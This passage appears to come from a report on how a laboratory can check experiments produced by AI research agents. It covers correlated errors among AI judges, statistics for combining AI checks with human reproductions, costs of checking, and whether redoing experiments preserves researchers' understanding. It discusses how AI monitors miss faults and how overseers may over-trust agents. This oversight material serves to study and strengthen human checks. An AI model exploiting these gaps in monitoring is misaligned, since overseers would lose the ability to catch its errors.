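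Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the program with Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the same evidence as the annotators. Claude recognised more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The researchers recommend using the two together. A laboratory could run the program first, pass the numbers it can't settle to a language model, and have people look up those that matter most.

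### Errors that models share

Adding more AI reproducers helps much less than expected to catch the faults that one misses, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated AI judges' errors are, using nine models from seven developers. Each model had to decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Dividing the nine judges by the design effect, 1 + 8 × 0.391, gives about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes.

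The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Agreement between AI reproducers should therefore reassure a laboratory much less than the number of reproducers suggests.

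Using different models makes AI judges less likely to share errors, but doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Pairs of judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for pairs of different models.

Judging sentences is very different from redoing experiments, and people's errors are correlated too. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators on the same task is 5.8 votes. These numbers don't measure how many faults two AI reproducers would both miss, but they are a reason for a laboratory to vary the kind of check as well as the model. A program that matches numbers to files, a run with new random seeds and a language model that reads the logs can each go wrong, but they are less likely to go wrong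 for the same reason.

### Whether people are still needed

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue for handing the checks to AI. They claim that nothing a reviewer contributes depends on being human, and that anyone who plans to remain the reviewer is betting that agents will stop improving. Agents also do checks that people rarely have time for, and have already attempted to reproduce calculations from more than a hundred published papers.

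The trial gives this argument some support, since the human-only teams missed most of the known errors. Coverage matters even more. An AI that checks all 1,000 experiments on a list and catches half the faults will find far more of them than people who redo 60 and catch every fault in those. AI checks of every experiment are probably already more useful for finding individual faults than human checks of a small sample, provided that someone confirms what the AI flags.

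A laboratory also needs to know how many faults the AI missed, and it can't learn this from the AI's own verdicts. A second AI will miss some of the same ones. People can plant errors to measure what share the AI catches, but this only covers the kinds of fault they thought of planting. A person who redoes an experiment may find a fault that nobody predicted.

Gusev and Bernal Neira accept part of this reply. They agree that human reviewers' errors are less correlated with an AI author's errors than AI reviewers' errors are, and that using another developer's model to review only narrows the difference. They also say that a person or institution must remain responsible for acting on a review, and the random audits they propose would still need experts.

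A laboratory can test whether people are still needed. If people redo 300 randomly chosen experiments that the AI passed and find no faults, the rule of three implies that people would find faults in at most about 1% of all the experiments the AI passes. The laboratory could then use a smaller human sample until it changes the model that does the research or the one that does the checks.

### Combining AI checks with a human sample

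A laboratory can combine AI and human checks in a single estimate of its error rate. AI reproducers check every experiment, people redo a random sample, and the laboratory uses the differences between their verdicts to correct the error rate estimated from the AI checks. Survey statisticians call this kind of design double sampling, because it combines a cheap measurement of many items with an expensive one of a few. Machine learning researchers call the same correction prediction-powered inference.

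Suppose AI reproducers check 1,000 experiments and flag 80 as faulty. People then redo 60 experiments drawn at random from all 1,000, without knowing what the AI concluded:

| | People find a fault | People find no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged it | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AI passed it | 3 | 52 | 55 |
| Total | 7 | 53 | 60 |

Count a fault as 1 and no fault as 0, and let d be the human verdict minus the AI's verdict for each experiment in the sample. Then d is 1 when the AI missed a fault, −1 when it flagged a sound experiment, and 0 when the two agree. The estimated error rate is

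p = (share the AI flagged in the whole list) + (average of d in the sample)

In the example, that is 0.08 + (3 − 1)/60, or 11.3%.

The AI checked the whole list, so the only sampling error comes from the correction. With n human reproductions, the variance of the estimate is the variance of d divided by n. Since d² is 1 whenever the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise, this is

variance of p = (D − (average of d)²) ÷ n

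where D is the share of the sample on which people and AI disagree. Here D is 4/60, so the variance is (0.0667 − 0.0011) ÷ 60, or about 0.0011. The standard error is the square root of that, 3.3 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6.5 points.

| Evidence used | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdicts on all 1,000 | 8.0% | Unknown, because nobody has checked the AI |
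| 60 human reproductions | 11.7% (7 of 60) | About 8.1 points |
| Both | 11.3% | About 6.5 points |

Without the AI, people would have to redo about 94 experiments instead of 60 to get a margin of 6.5 points. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human checks by more than half if the AI judge is no more capable than the model it judges.

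#### When the AI verdicts make the estimate worse

The AI's verdicts help only if they agree with people's often enough. The estimate from the human sample alone has a variance of h(1 − h) ÷ n, where h is the share of the sample in which people found a fault. In the example, h(1 − h) is about 0.10, so the AI's verdicts improve the estimate if people and AI disagree on fewer than about 10% of experiments. If the AI had missed the same 3 faults but flagged 9 sound experiments instead of 1, the margin would have been about 11 points, and the laboratory would have got a better estimate by ignoring the AI.

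A lab can estimate the overall error rate by treating the 80 experiments that the AI flagged and the 920 that it passed as separate strata. People found faults in 4 of the 5 flagged experiments they redid, which suggests 64 faults among all the flagged experiments. They found faults in 3 of the 55 passed experiments they redid, which suggests about 50 among all those passed. The total is 114, or 11.4%, with a margin of error of about 6.2 percentage points. If the AI's verdicts were no better than chance, the error rate would be about the same in both groups, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from the human sample alone.

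In this version, more human work would help most on the experiments that the AI passed, because most of the uncertainty is about faults among them. Even if people redid all 80 flagged experiments in addition to the 55 others, the margin would fall only to about 5.5 points. If they redid only the flagged experiments, they would find about 64 faults and report an error rate of 6.4%, which leaves out the faults that the AI missed. For the most precise estimate from 60 reproductions, they should redo about 8 flagged experiments and 52 that the AI passed. They should still confirm any other flagged result before someone relies on it or throws it away, but that work is separate from estimating the error rate.

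#### What the combined estimate leaves out

The margin of 6.5 points is rough because it depends on only four disagreements. If people and AI had agreed on all 60 experiments, the formula would have given a margin of zero, even though by the rule of three they could still disagree on up to 5% of the list.

The estimate is also calculated as if the human verdicts were always right, so the laboratory still has to correct it for the human reproducers' sensitivity, the share of faulty experiments they catch. If that is 0.7, and someone has already weeded out their false alarms, the corrected error rate is 16.2%, with a margin of at least 9.3 points. If people and AI tend to miss the same faults, combining their checks doesn't help with those faults, and only a better estimate of the human reproducers' sensitivity would.

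The correction also depends on people reaching their verdicts independently. If they first see that the AI judged an experiment sound, they may stop looking for errors, as the AI-assisted teams in the trial may have done. They would then disagree with the AI less often, and the laboratory would report a lower error rate with a smaller margin of error, although neither the experiments nor the AI had improved. Disagreements also become misleadingly rare if developers use the same sample to improve the AI reproducer and then to correct for its mistakes. They need a fresh sample for the new version, because it has been adjusted to avoid the mistakes found in the old sample.

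## What the checks cost

AI reproducers can do a first pass more cheaply, but a laboratory still needs people to redo a sample, and their time can cost more than all the experiments on the list. Costs differ between programmes mostly because of how deeply each one checks.

### Published costs by depth

| Check | Cost | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun for an economics journal | 365 dollars per article | Labour, compute, data access and set-up, as estimated by a model |
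| Rerun at the American Economic Association | 750 dollars per article | The data editor's work, but probably not compute |
| Rewrite of a machine learning paper by a person | 48 hours for a partial replication | Unattended computer runs, but not grading |
| Rewrite of a machine learning paper by an AI agent, early 2025 | 466 dollars per attempt | 400 dollars for the agent's model and 66 for an AI judge |
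| Repeat of a cancer biology experiment | About 40,000 dollars | The whole project's spending, including unfinished experiments |
| Simulated audit of a laboratory's papers | 169 dollars per published paper | Auditors' salaries, with no experiments redone |

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* cites the 365 dollars as an average across ten leading economics journals, but nobody averaged actual bills. The number comes from a model in *Economics of Research Reproducibility* (2022), which uses rough figures from cascad, an agency that reruns researchers' code. If one team checked 1,815 articles over three years, each would cost 326 euros (365 dollars):

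- 150 euros for ten hours of work at 15 euros an hour
- 11 euros for 11 hours on a rented cloud machine
- about 28 euros as a share of the 50,000 euros it takes to set up the service
- about 138 euros as a share of the cost of getting access to 50 restricted databases, at 5,000 euros each.

Set-up and data access make up half the total cost, and their cost per article falls as more articles share them. If two teams divided the same articles, the total would rise to 491 euros per article. In *The Economics of Computational Reproducibility*, a later version of the same work, Hurlin, Colliard and Pérignon (2024) estimate that journals could halve their costs by coordinating. An AI laboratory already has access to its data, but it will pay its checkers far more than 15 euros an hour.

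The American Economic Association (AEA) employs undergraduates at Cornell University to rerun authors' code. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022) gives the students' starting wage as 13.45 dollars an hour. At the five hours per check once reported for Cornell, the student's wages come to about 67 dollars, less than a tenth of the 750 dollars. Much of the rest presumably pays for training, supervision and repeat checks. A more experienced student and then the data editor review every report, and the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing* counts 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts, or 1.6 per manuscript. Cornell donates the computing time. A laboratory that budgets only for the hours spent running code will therefore budget far too little.

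For rewrites, *PaperBench* recorded the hours of eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. They made three attempts at each of four papers and could use AI assistants. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% of the available marks after 48 hours. But a paper is much bigger than an experiment, and the 20 papers in the full benchmark averaged 416 separately graded requirements. Eight hours to rerun an experiment and 40 to rewrite it are plausible figures for planning, but each laboratory will have to replace them with its own.

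The cost of AI rewrites may have fallen since early 2025. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) puts a full evaluation on PaperBench's 20 papers at about 832 dollars under its grading setup, or 42 dollars per paper, though this may cover only the grading. In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli propose a public service in which AI agents would check 15,000 papers over three years for 10 million dollars. That is about 670 dollars per paper, including the cost of building the system, but it is a proposed budget rather than a measured cost.

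Repeating physical experiments costs far more than any of this. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology took eight years and about 2 million dollars to complete 50 experiments.

The audit figure from Barnett and colleagues is low because it spreads the cost over all published papers, and auditors examine only 1.94% of them. The cost per audited paper is about 8,700 dollars, roughly a month of an auditor's salary. But they say they assumed that an auditor checks ten papers a month, which would cost about 875 dollars per audited paper and 17 dollars per published one. Either the assumption or the total seems to be wrong by a factor of ten.

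### When checking costs more than producing

In the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one's labels, at a cost of about 22 dollars per agent-hour. At that rate, an experiment costs 110 dollars if it takes five agent-hours. If a researcher's time costs the laboratory 100 dollars an hour, a 40-hour rewrite costs 4,000 dollars, about as much as 36 new experiments.

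If producing an experiment costs a and redoing it costs c, a laboratory spends more on checks than on production once it redoes more than a/c of its experiments. With these figures, the threshold is 2.75% for rewrites and 13.75% for eight-hour reruns. If agents come to cost half as much while people cost the same, both thresholds halve. A laboratory that keeps redoing the same fraction equally thoroughly will therefore spend a growing share of its budget on checks as agents get cheaper.

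### A budget for 1,000 experiments a month

Suppose agents finish 1,000 experiments a month and people redo 59 of them, enough for a 95% chance of exposing at least one fault if 5% of experiments are faulty and the checks are perfect. If each takes 8 hours to redo, the work takes 472 hours a month, or about three full-time employees working about 160 hours each. If each takes 40 hours, the work takes 2,360 hours, or about 15 employees. It then costs 236,000 dollars a month, more than twice the 110,000 dollars it cost to produce all 1,000 experiments.

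Now suppose the agents' output grows tenfold:

| | 1,000 experiments a month | 10,000 experiments a month |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments redone | 59 | 59 |
| Upper limit on the error rate if all 59 pass | About 5% | About 5% |
| Chance that people redo a given faulty experiment | 5.9% | 0.59% |
| Faulty experiments nobody redoes, at an error rate of 5% | About 47 | About 497 |
| People needed to redo 5.9%, at 8 hours each | 3 | 30 |
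| People needed to redo 5.9%, at 40 hours each | 15 | 148 |

The same 15 people can still measure how reliable the laboratory's experiments are overall, for about a fifth of what the experiments cost to produce. But they provide only a tenth as much protection against any particular mistake. To keep the original level of protection as it grows, the laboratory has to hire people in proportion to its agents' output.

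The staffing figures are minimums. If reproducers catch only 60% of faults, they need to redo 99 experiments, which takes 25 people at 40 hours per experiment. If 7 of the 59 reproductions fail, having a second person repeat each of them adds almost two people. Measuring the reproducers' accuracy on 40 experiments with planted faults and 40 sound ones takes another 3,200 hours, or 20 months of one person's work, and the laboratory may have to repeat this measurement when it changes models.

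A small team doesn't have enough people to do this every month, but it could spread 59 rewrites over a year, which takes between one and two people. It would then have to wait a year for its estimate, and if it changed models in the meantime, the estimate would cover a mixture of old and new agents.

### When compute costs more than the person

Computing time is only 3% of the cost of checking an article in cascad's estimate, but it can be nearly all of the cost for experiments that train large models. A run that uses 256 graphics processors for two weeks takes about 86,000 processor-hours. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per processor-hour, repeating it costs 172,000 dollars, 43 times as much as paying a person for the 40-hour rewrite. Comparing two methods takes at least two such runs, and using more seeds multiplies the cost.

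Repeating the experiment at a smaller scale saves money. The compute to train a language model grows roughly with model size times the amount of data, so a model a tenth of the size, trained on a tenth of the data, costs about a hundredth as much, or 1,700 dollars here. But an effect can shrink or disappear as models grow, and some faults appear only in large runs, such as unstable training or a data file that runs out and starts again from the beginning. If a small repeat disagrees with a large original, nobody can tell at first whether the agent made a mistake or the change in scale altered the result.

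To separate the two explanations, the reproducer can also run the agent's code at the small scale. If her code and the agent's give different results there, scale can't be the reason. If the results match, her code probably does the same thing as the agent's, and she can use the logs to check that the large run used the same code. The large result could still have been due to luck.

Saved copies of the model allow other partial checks. Rescoring the final model takes very little compute and can expose a misreported score or a faulty scoring script, but not a problem in training. The reproducer can also pick a random 1% of the training run, rerun it from the copy saved just before it, and check whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy. This takes 1% of the compute of the full training run and shows whether that stretch used the data and settings in the report. It will probably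 miss a problem that affected only a short stretch elsewhere.

Checking the code without running it is cheaper still. PaperBench has a version in which an AI judge only reads the code, which cuts the cost of grading from $66 to about $10. But reading the code is a poor substitute for running it, since one model's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

A laboratory can save money by redoing a smaller share of its expensive experiments rather than excluding them entirely. If two groups of experiments have similar error rates, the laboratory gets the most precise estimate for a given budget by making each group's sampling fraction proportional to 1/√c, where c is the cost of redoing one experiment. An experiment that costs 100 times as much to redo should therefore be a tenth as likely to be selected.

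### What a wrong result costs

Brodeur and Barbarioli cite an estimate that 28 billion dollars of biomedical spending goes to irreproducible preclinical research (work done before any tests on people). This figure doesn't help much in deciding whether to check a particular experiment, because it covers only the money spent on irreproducible studies and leaves out the damage done when others rely on them.

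To decide about one experiment, let L be the loss if people or agents build on its result and it is wrong. With an error rate p and a sensitivity s, a check that costs c pays for itself if

p × s × L > c

If 5% of experiments contain an error, a 4,000-dollar rewrite that catches 70% of errors pays for itself only when L, the loss from an uncaught error, is more than about 114,000 dollars. An 800-dollar rerun that catches only 30% pays for itself above about 53,000 dollars, so the weaker check can be the better buy when less is at stake.

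If a mistake only wastes agents' time, $114,000 is a lot of waste, since it would pay for more than 1,000 further experiments. Because agents are cheap, producing a wrong result and building on it both cost little. A check is much easier to justify if the result will decide something expensive, such as the $172,000 training run, the release of a model or several months of a researcher's work.

The 59 rewrites would expose about two faults a month, at 114,000 dollars per fault, which makes random checks an expensive way to find mistakes. The checks are worth the money mainly if the laboratory uses the error rate to make decisions about all 1,000 experiments, such as whether to trust a new model with research or to require a second check before acting on its results.

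### Checking early or waiting

Most results never matter to anyone, so there is a case for checking only those that do. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2020) makes this case by modelling a scientific community under two policies. Researchers either replicated every finding before publishing it, or published first and replicated only the findings that attracted interest. The second policy produced knowledge more efficiently under a variety of assumptions, even though more of the published findings were wrong.

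A simple calculation shows when this holds for a laboratory. Let k be the chance that anyone uses a result, and D the cost of the work that builds on a wrong result before a late check exposes it. If checks are perfect, an early check always costs c. Waiting costs k(c + pD) on average, because the laboratory pays for a check only if someone uses the result, but by then it may also have lost D. Checking early is therefore cheaper if

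D > c(1 − k) ÷ (kp)

| Chance that anyone uses the result | Check a 4,000-dollar experiment early if the damage before a late check would exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 720,000 dollars |
| 50% | 80,000 dollars |
| 90% | 8,900 dollars |

Here c is $4,000 and p is 5%. Waiting to check is better for most routine results, as Lewandowsky and Oberauer argue. Early checks make sense for results the laboratory already knows it will use.

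Relying on interest alone has three problems. Agents can build hundreds of further experiments on a wrong result before any person notices that it has become important, so D may grow much faster than it does among human scientists. A laboratory could limit this by having its computing system automatically request a check once, say, ten later experiments depend on a result. Wrong negative results also tend to go unchecked, because nobody builds on an idea that seems not to work. Finally, the laboratory still needs to check a small random sample of the remaining results to estimate its error rate.

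### Making each check cheaper

Reproducers spend much of their time finding out what the original researcher did. Vilhuber and colleagues report that assessing the data is one of the longest tasks, since some papers combine dozens of sources and describe them badly. Surprisingly often, authors also leave out a significant part of their code or forget to list the add-on software it needs. Cascad's checks took twice as long as Cornell's. *Economics of Research Reproducibility* attributes the difference to more confidential data and to authors who didn't follow the guidelines closely.

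Agents can remove most of this work if the laboratory requires it of them:

- **Complete logs.** If every reported number points to the run and file it came from, the reproducer doesn't have to search for it, and she can find the cause of a mismatch faster.
- **Fixed environments.** The agent saves the exact software versions, data and settings with the experiment, along with one script that runs everything. The reproducer can then start work at once, even if the laboratory has since changed its systems.
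- **Smaller claims.** A report that makes one claim about one comparison takes less work to check than one with dozens of results.

These requirements apply to all 1,000 experiments because nobody knows in advance which 59 will be redone. If meeting them takes an agent an extra 15 minutes per experiment, they cost 5,500 dollars a month and pay for themselves if they save each reproducer about an hour. If meeting them takes two hours per experiment, they cost 44,000 dollars a month and have to save each reproducer seven and a half hours. That saving is plausible for a 40-hour rewrite, but it is nearly all the time an eight-hour rerun takes.

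## Whether redoing experiments keeps researchers' understanding sound

A laboratory has more reason to ask its own researchers to spend 40 hours on each rewrite, instead of paying outsiders, if they learn something they can use afterwards. Researchers who have redone a few experiments might judge the rest better, because they would have seen what a report leaves out.

Understanding can mean at least three things here. In the arithmetic experiment, a researcher might know how the agent got its result, including that its script sorted the test problems along with the rest. She might be able to predict what would change it, such as tuning the learning rate for random order. Or she might know how far to trust the agent, such as how often its claims about training speed hold up when someone rewrites the code.

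A researcher who redoes 3 experiments out of 1,000 will learn how those 3 worked, but she still depends on reports for the other 997. The work is worth two or three weeks of her time only if it improves her predictions about the other experiments or her sense of how many of the reports to believe.

### What laser builders couldn't learn from papers

The classic evidence that reports leave things out comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, and articles about it soon appeared. Several laboratories tried to build one from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone who had worked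 there.

People who had built the laser knew which details mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which everyone then thought insignificant. He said he noticed this only because of his earlier experience. Builders also learnt what they could ignore. One laboratory was given equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossibly difficult. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both kinds worked.

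Scientists left out some of the missing knowledge on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". An AI laboratory can deal with deliberate omissions by making its agents save their code and logs, but knowledge that nobody thought to write down is harder to deal with. Collins (2001) counts both kinds as tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that scientists can pass on in person but have not put, or cannot put, into words.

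Machine learning has gaps of this kind too. Falck and colleagues describe a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it, and say that replicating it usually brings out details it left unspecified. In their study, though, AI agents did the replicating, so any lessons were learned by the agents rather than by people. Running an agent's code on a suitable machine also takes no manual skill, so the laser study supports rewriting the code much better than it supports rerunning it.

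People can get something to work without being able to explain it. One laser builder told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how his devices worked. He could make the devices work, but he would have had trouble predicting what would happen if he changed the design.

### Feeling that you understand

Researchers may also be poor judges of whether they need the practice. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, without noticing. They describe three illusions:

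- Scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, for example because a model predicts it accurately.
- They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are only exploring those that AI tools are good at testing.
- They may believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

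Most of the evidence for the first illusion comes from outside research laboratories. In one experiment Messeri and Crockett cite, people who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although they had learnt nothing about it. In other experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook the information they found for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated how much they knew. A researcher who reads fluent reports all day is in a similar position, but none of the participants were scientists judging results in their own field.

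Messeri and Crockett think the risk may be low when scientists use AI for work they could do themselves, such as code they could write given enough time. This supports occasional rewrites, which help people keep that ability. A researcher who has to write the data preparation herself will also quickly find out if she doesn't know how it works. But Messeri and Crockett leave open whether expertise protects people from these illusions, and they list which interventions would help as a question for future research.

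Redoing a random sample would do little about the second illusion, because the sample comes from the experiments that agents ran and can't include questions that nobody gave them. It could also create a new illusion, since a researcher who has redone three of 1,000 experiments may feel that she understands the rest.

### What people learn when AI does part of the work

Randomised trials give the best evidence that doing the work matters for understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on the library without AI.

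The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). They also give it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the AI group scored lower either way. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people in the other group did not.

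The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them by themselves. If they are right, much of what people learn from a rewrite comes from its frustrating parts. Anthropic, where the trial was carried out as part of a fellowship programme, says people will still need to be able to find errors in order to oversee AI.

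How people used the assistant seemed to matter as much as whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of 24 of the AI users and sorted them into six groups. The 12 who relied on AI to write or debug their code were in groups that averaged below 40%, while the 12 who asked for explanations were in groups that averaged at least 65%. Two of those who asked for explanations had AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86%. These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more inclined to ask questions in the first place.

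A logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) provides similar evidence. Participants solved puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. However, people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask, which weakens this evidence.

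Long-term evidence is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who practised more in a style that the study associates with AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams for two elite contests. Among people who began in the AI era and reached one of those contests, those who shifted more towards that style tended to perform better without AI. The study suggests that the contests select people who use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it. It did not randomly assign users to a style, so it can't show whether the style caused these differences.

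A laboratory can't settle this question with its own usage data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use at work cover millions of interactions but don't measure learning, while the experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants. According to the paper, the only effect beyond dispute is that people perform better while they have AI's help.

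These studies all compared people who did a task with and without AI, or who used AI in different ways. None tested people who only read a finished report, which is what most researchers would do with an agent's experiment. Those readers would probably learn even less than the programmers who had AI write their code, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning than the chat assistant they tested. But doing well on a quiz about a library is very different from predicting whether an experiment will hold up. The trials and the finding that AI-assisted teams caught fewer major errors are good reasons to have reproducers write their own code before they turn to AI, but they are only indirect evidence that reproducers will judge other experiments better.

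### Replication in the classroom

University teachers have used replication to train students for years. In the Collaborative Replications and Education Project (CREP), which began in 2013, psychology students repeat published studies as part of their coursework. *Publishing Research With Undergraduate Students via Replication Work* (Wagge, Brandt and colleagues, 2019) describes how volunteers support the students from the first plan to publication. The project has produced data that other researchers can use, but those data don't measure what the students learnt.

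The US National Science Foundation has since funded a comparison through a grant announced in Avila University's *Wagge Wins Historic $267,741 Grant* (2022). The abstract of Wagge's later talk, *How do replication projects compare to traditional models of course-based research*, says the team has collected data comparing CREP with more traditional student projects, but it doesn't give the results.

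Most other accounts rely on impressions. Jekel et al. (2019), in *How to teach open science principles in the undergraduate curriculum*, recommend replications for student theses and say that students learn about study design and statistics by doing them. FORRT's *Registered Replication Reports in the Classroom* summarises a course in which students gained practical insights but worried about having the support to keep using them. Students may well be right about what they learnt, but a popular course isn't necessarily an effective one. In the Trio trial, enjoyment was high in both groups although one learnt much less.

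Pownall, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching open and reproducible scholarship*, looked for stronger evidence. They screened 866 papers on teaching students about open and reproducible research, including by replication, and kept fewer than 40. They had hoped to learn what such teaching causes, but found so few experiments that they instead described what tends to accompany it, such as better scientific literacy and more engagement. Students who choose these courses, or teachers who offer them, may already differ from others. None of this evidence comes from courses in which students reproduce machine learning papers, the closest match to an AI laboratory.

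### How far a few reproductions carry

Even if people learn a lot from redoing an experiment, what they learn may not apply to many others. Suppose a laboratory's 1,000 experiments fall into 20 kinds, such as training runs, evaluations and data filtering. A researcher who redoes three experiments sees at most three kinds. At OpenAI, agents' success rates differed more than threefold between two kinds of task, so experience with one kind can be a bad guide to another. Her experience will also go out of date when the laboratory changes models.

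Personal experience is an especially poor guide to how far to trust an agent. If 10% of experiments are faulty and a reproduction exposes 70% of faults, a researcher who redoes five experiments has a 70% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.93⁵). Even if reproduction exposed every fault, five clean results would be compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. A researcher who happens to find one fault in five may instead overestimate the error rate, assuming that a fifth of the results are wrong.

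None of the studies described here measured whether a run of successful reproductions makes researchers too trusting, but there are grounds for concern. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when they had a heavy workload and relied on it more as tasks got harder. Both conditions are common in a laboratory whose agents produce more than anyone can read. The simplest protection is to show everyone the combined results. If 20 researchers each redo five experiments, all of them can see 100 reproductions, which is far more informative than seeing only their own five.

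Rotating the work lets more people see more kinds of experiment. In a team of 30 that does 59 rewrites a year, each person would do about two, which take about two working weeks in total. That may not be enough to become good at it, since Collins told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that science is more like learning a language or culture than following formulae, and few people learn a language in two weeks a year. Beginners will also miss more faults and raise more false alarms, which makes the error rate harder to estimate. Pairing each beginner with an experienced reproducer would reduce both problems but take more hours per experiment.

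### Making the work instructive

Since a rerun leaves the reproducer few decisions to make and few errors to fix, a laboratory shouldn't count it as training.

A researcher can get more out of any reproduction by first writing down the result she expects, how sure she is, and one change she thinks would alter it. In the arithmetic experiment, the rerun showed that sorting saved 16% of the training steps. Without a prediction, she would see only that the code worked, but if she had predicted a saving of about 5%, she would have a reason to ask where the rest came from, and might open the sorting script and find the leaked test problems. Making the prediction takes a few minutes, and it fits the rule that reproducers shouldn't see the agent's number until they have locked in their own.

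She can also use the record of her predictions to check her confidence. If she was 90% sure of each of ten results and only six came out as she expected, she knows her confidence is too high, however much she feels she has learnt.

#### Passing it on

Someone who redoes an experiment may not share what she learns. The laser builders shared surprisingly little. Eight of the 21 possible pairs among the seven British laboratories had not heard of each other's work on the laser, and when Collins told the laboratories who else was working on it, they arranged no new contacts. He attributes this mainly to competition. The laboratory that struggled with its electrodes could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to another.

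People in one laboratory have more reason to share, so each reproducer could report to the whole team, though a written report may not be enough. Collins writes in his 1985 book *Changing Order*, quoted on the course page *Collins*, that no scientist built a working laser when the informant was a "middle man". A manager who summarises the reproducer's report for the team would be in much the same position.

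The successful laboratories learnt through visits, telephone calls and people who changed jobs. The nearest equivalent is for the reproducer to show her colleagues the code, explain where she went wrong and take questions. She could also ask everyone to predict each result before she reveals it. An hour of this for 30 people takes 30 working hours, nearly as much time as another rewrite, so it is worth doing for the surprising cases but not for every match.

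### A trial that would test the claim

A laboratory could test the claim by randomly assigning its researchers to two groups. Researchers in one group would each spend three weeks redoing three experiments. Those in the other would spend the same number of hours reading the reports, code and logs of the same experiments. Without the second group, the laboratory couldn't tell whether people had learnt from redoing the experiments or just from spending time on them.

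Afterwards, both groups would judge a fresh set of experiments that none of them had seen, without AI. The tasks should cover each meaning of understanding separately:

- To test whether they know how results come about, give them a report and ask which undocumented choices could have produced the number. The original code and logs contain the answers.
- To test whether they can predict what would change a result, describe a change, such as a larger model or a new dataset, and ask for the new result before anyone runs it.
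- To test how well they judge what to trust, ask for the probability that each reported result will survive a rewrite, then have other people do the rewrites.

The Brier score is a simple way to grade the probabilities. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the probability the researcher gave that a result would survive, and o is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a result a 90% chance of surviving scores 0.01 if it survives and 0.81 if it fails.

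Both groups should know the laboratory's overall failure rate. If 12% of results fail, a researcher who gives every result an 88% chance of holding up will get a Brier score of about 0.106 without understanding any of the experiments. Redoing experiments has improved her judgement of individual results only if she beats that score. Some of the test experiments should come from the areas the researchers worked on and some from other areas, to show whether what they learned applies more widely. A second test several months later would show whether they retain it.

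The trial would need about 30 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on the Trio quiz, and about 115 for an effect half that size. It would also need to enforce the ban on AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and the researchers had to switch to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recordings.

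None of the studies described here is a trial of this kind. The trial that compared human-only and AI-assisted teams counted the errors the teams found but didn't measure what they learnt from finding them. Pownall and colleagues' search ended in January 2022 and covered only students, so it would have missed any later trial with professional researchers.

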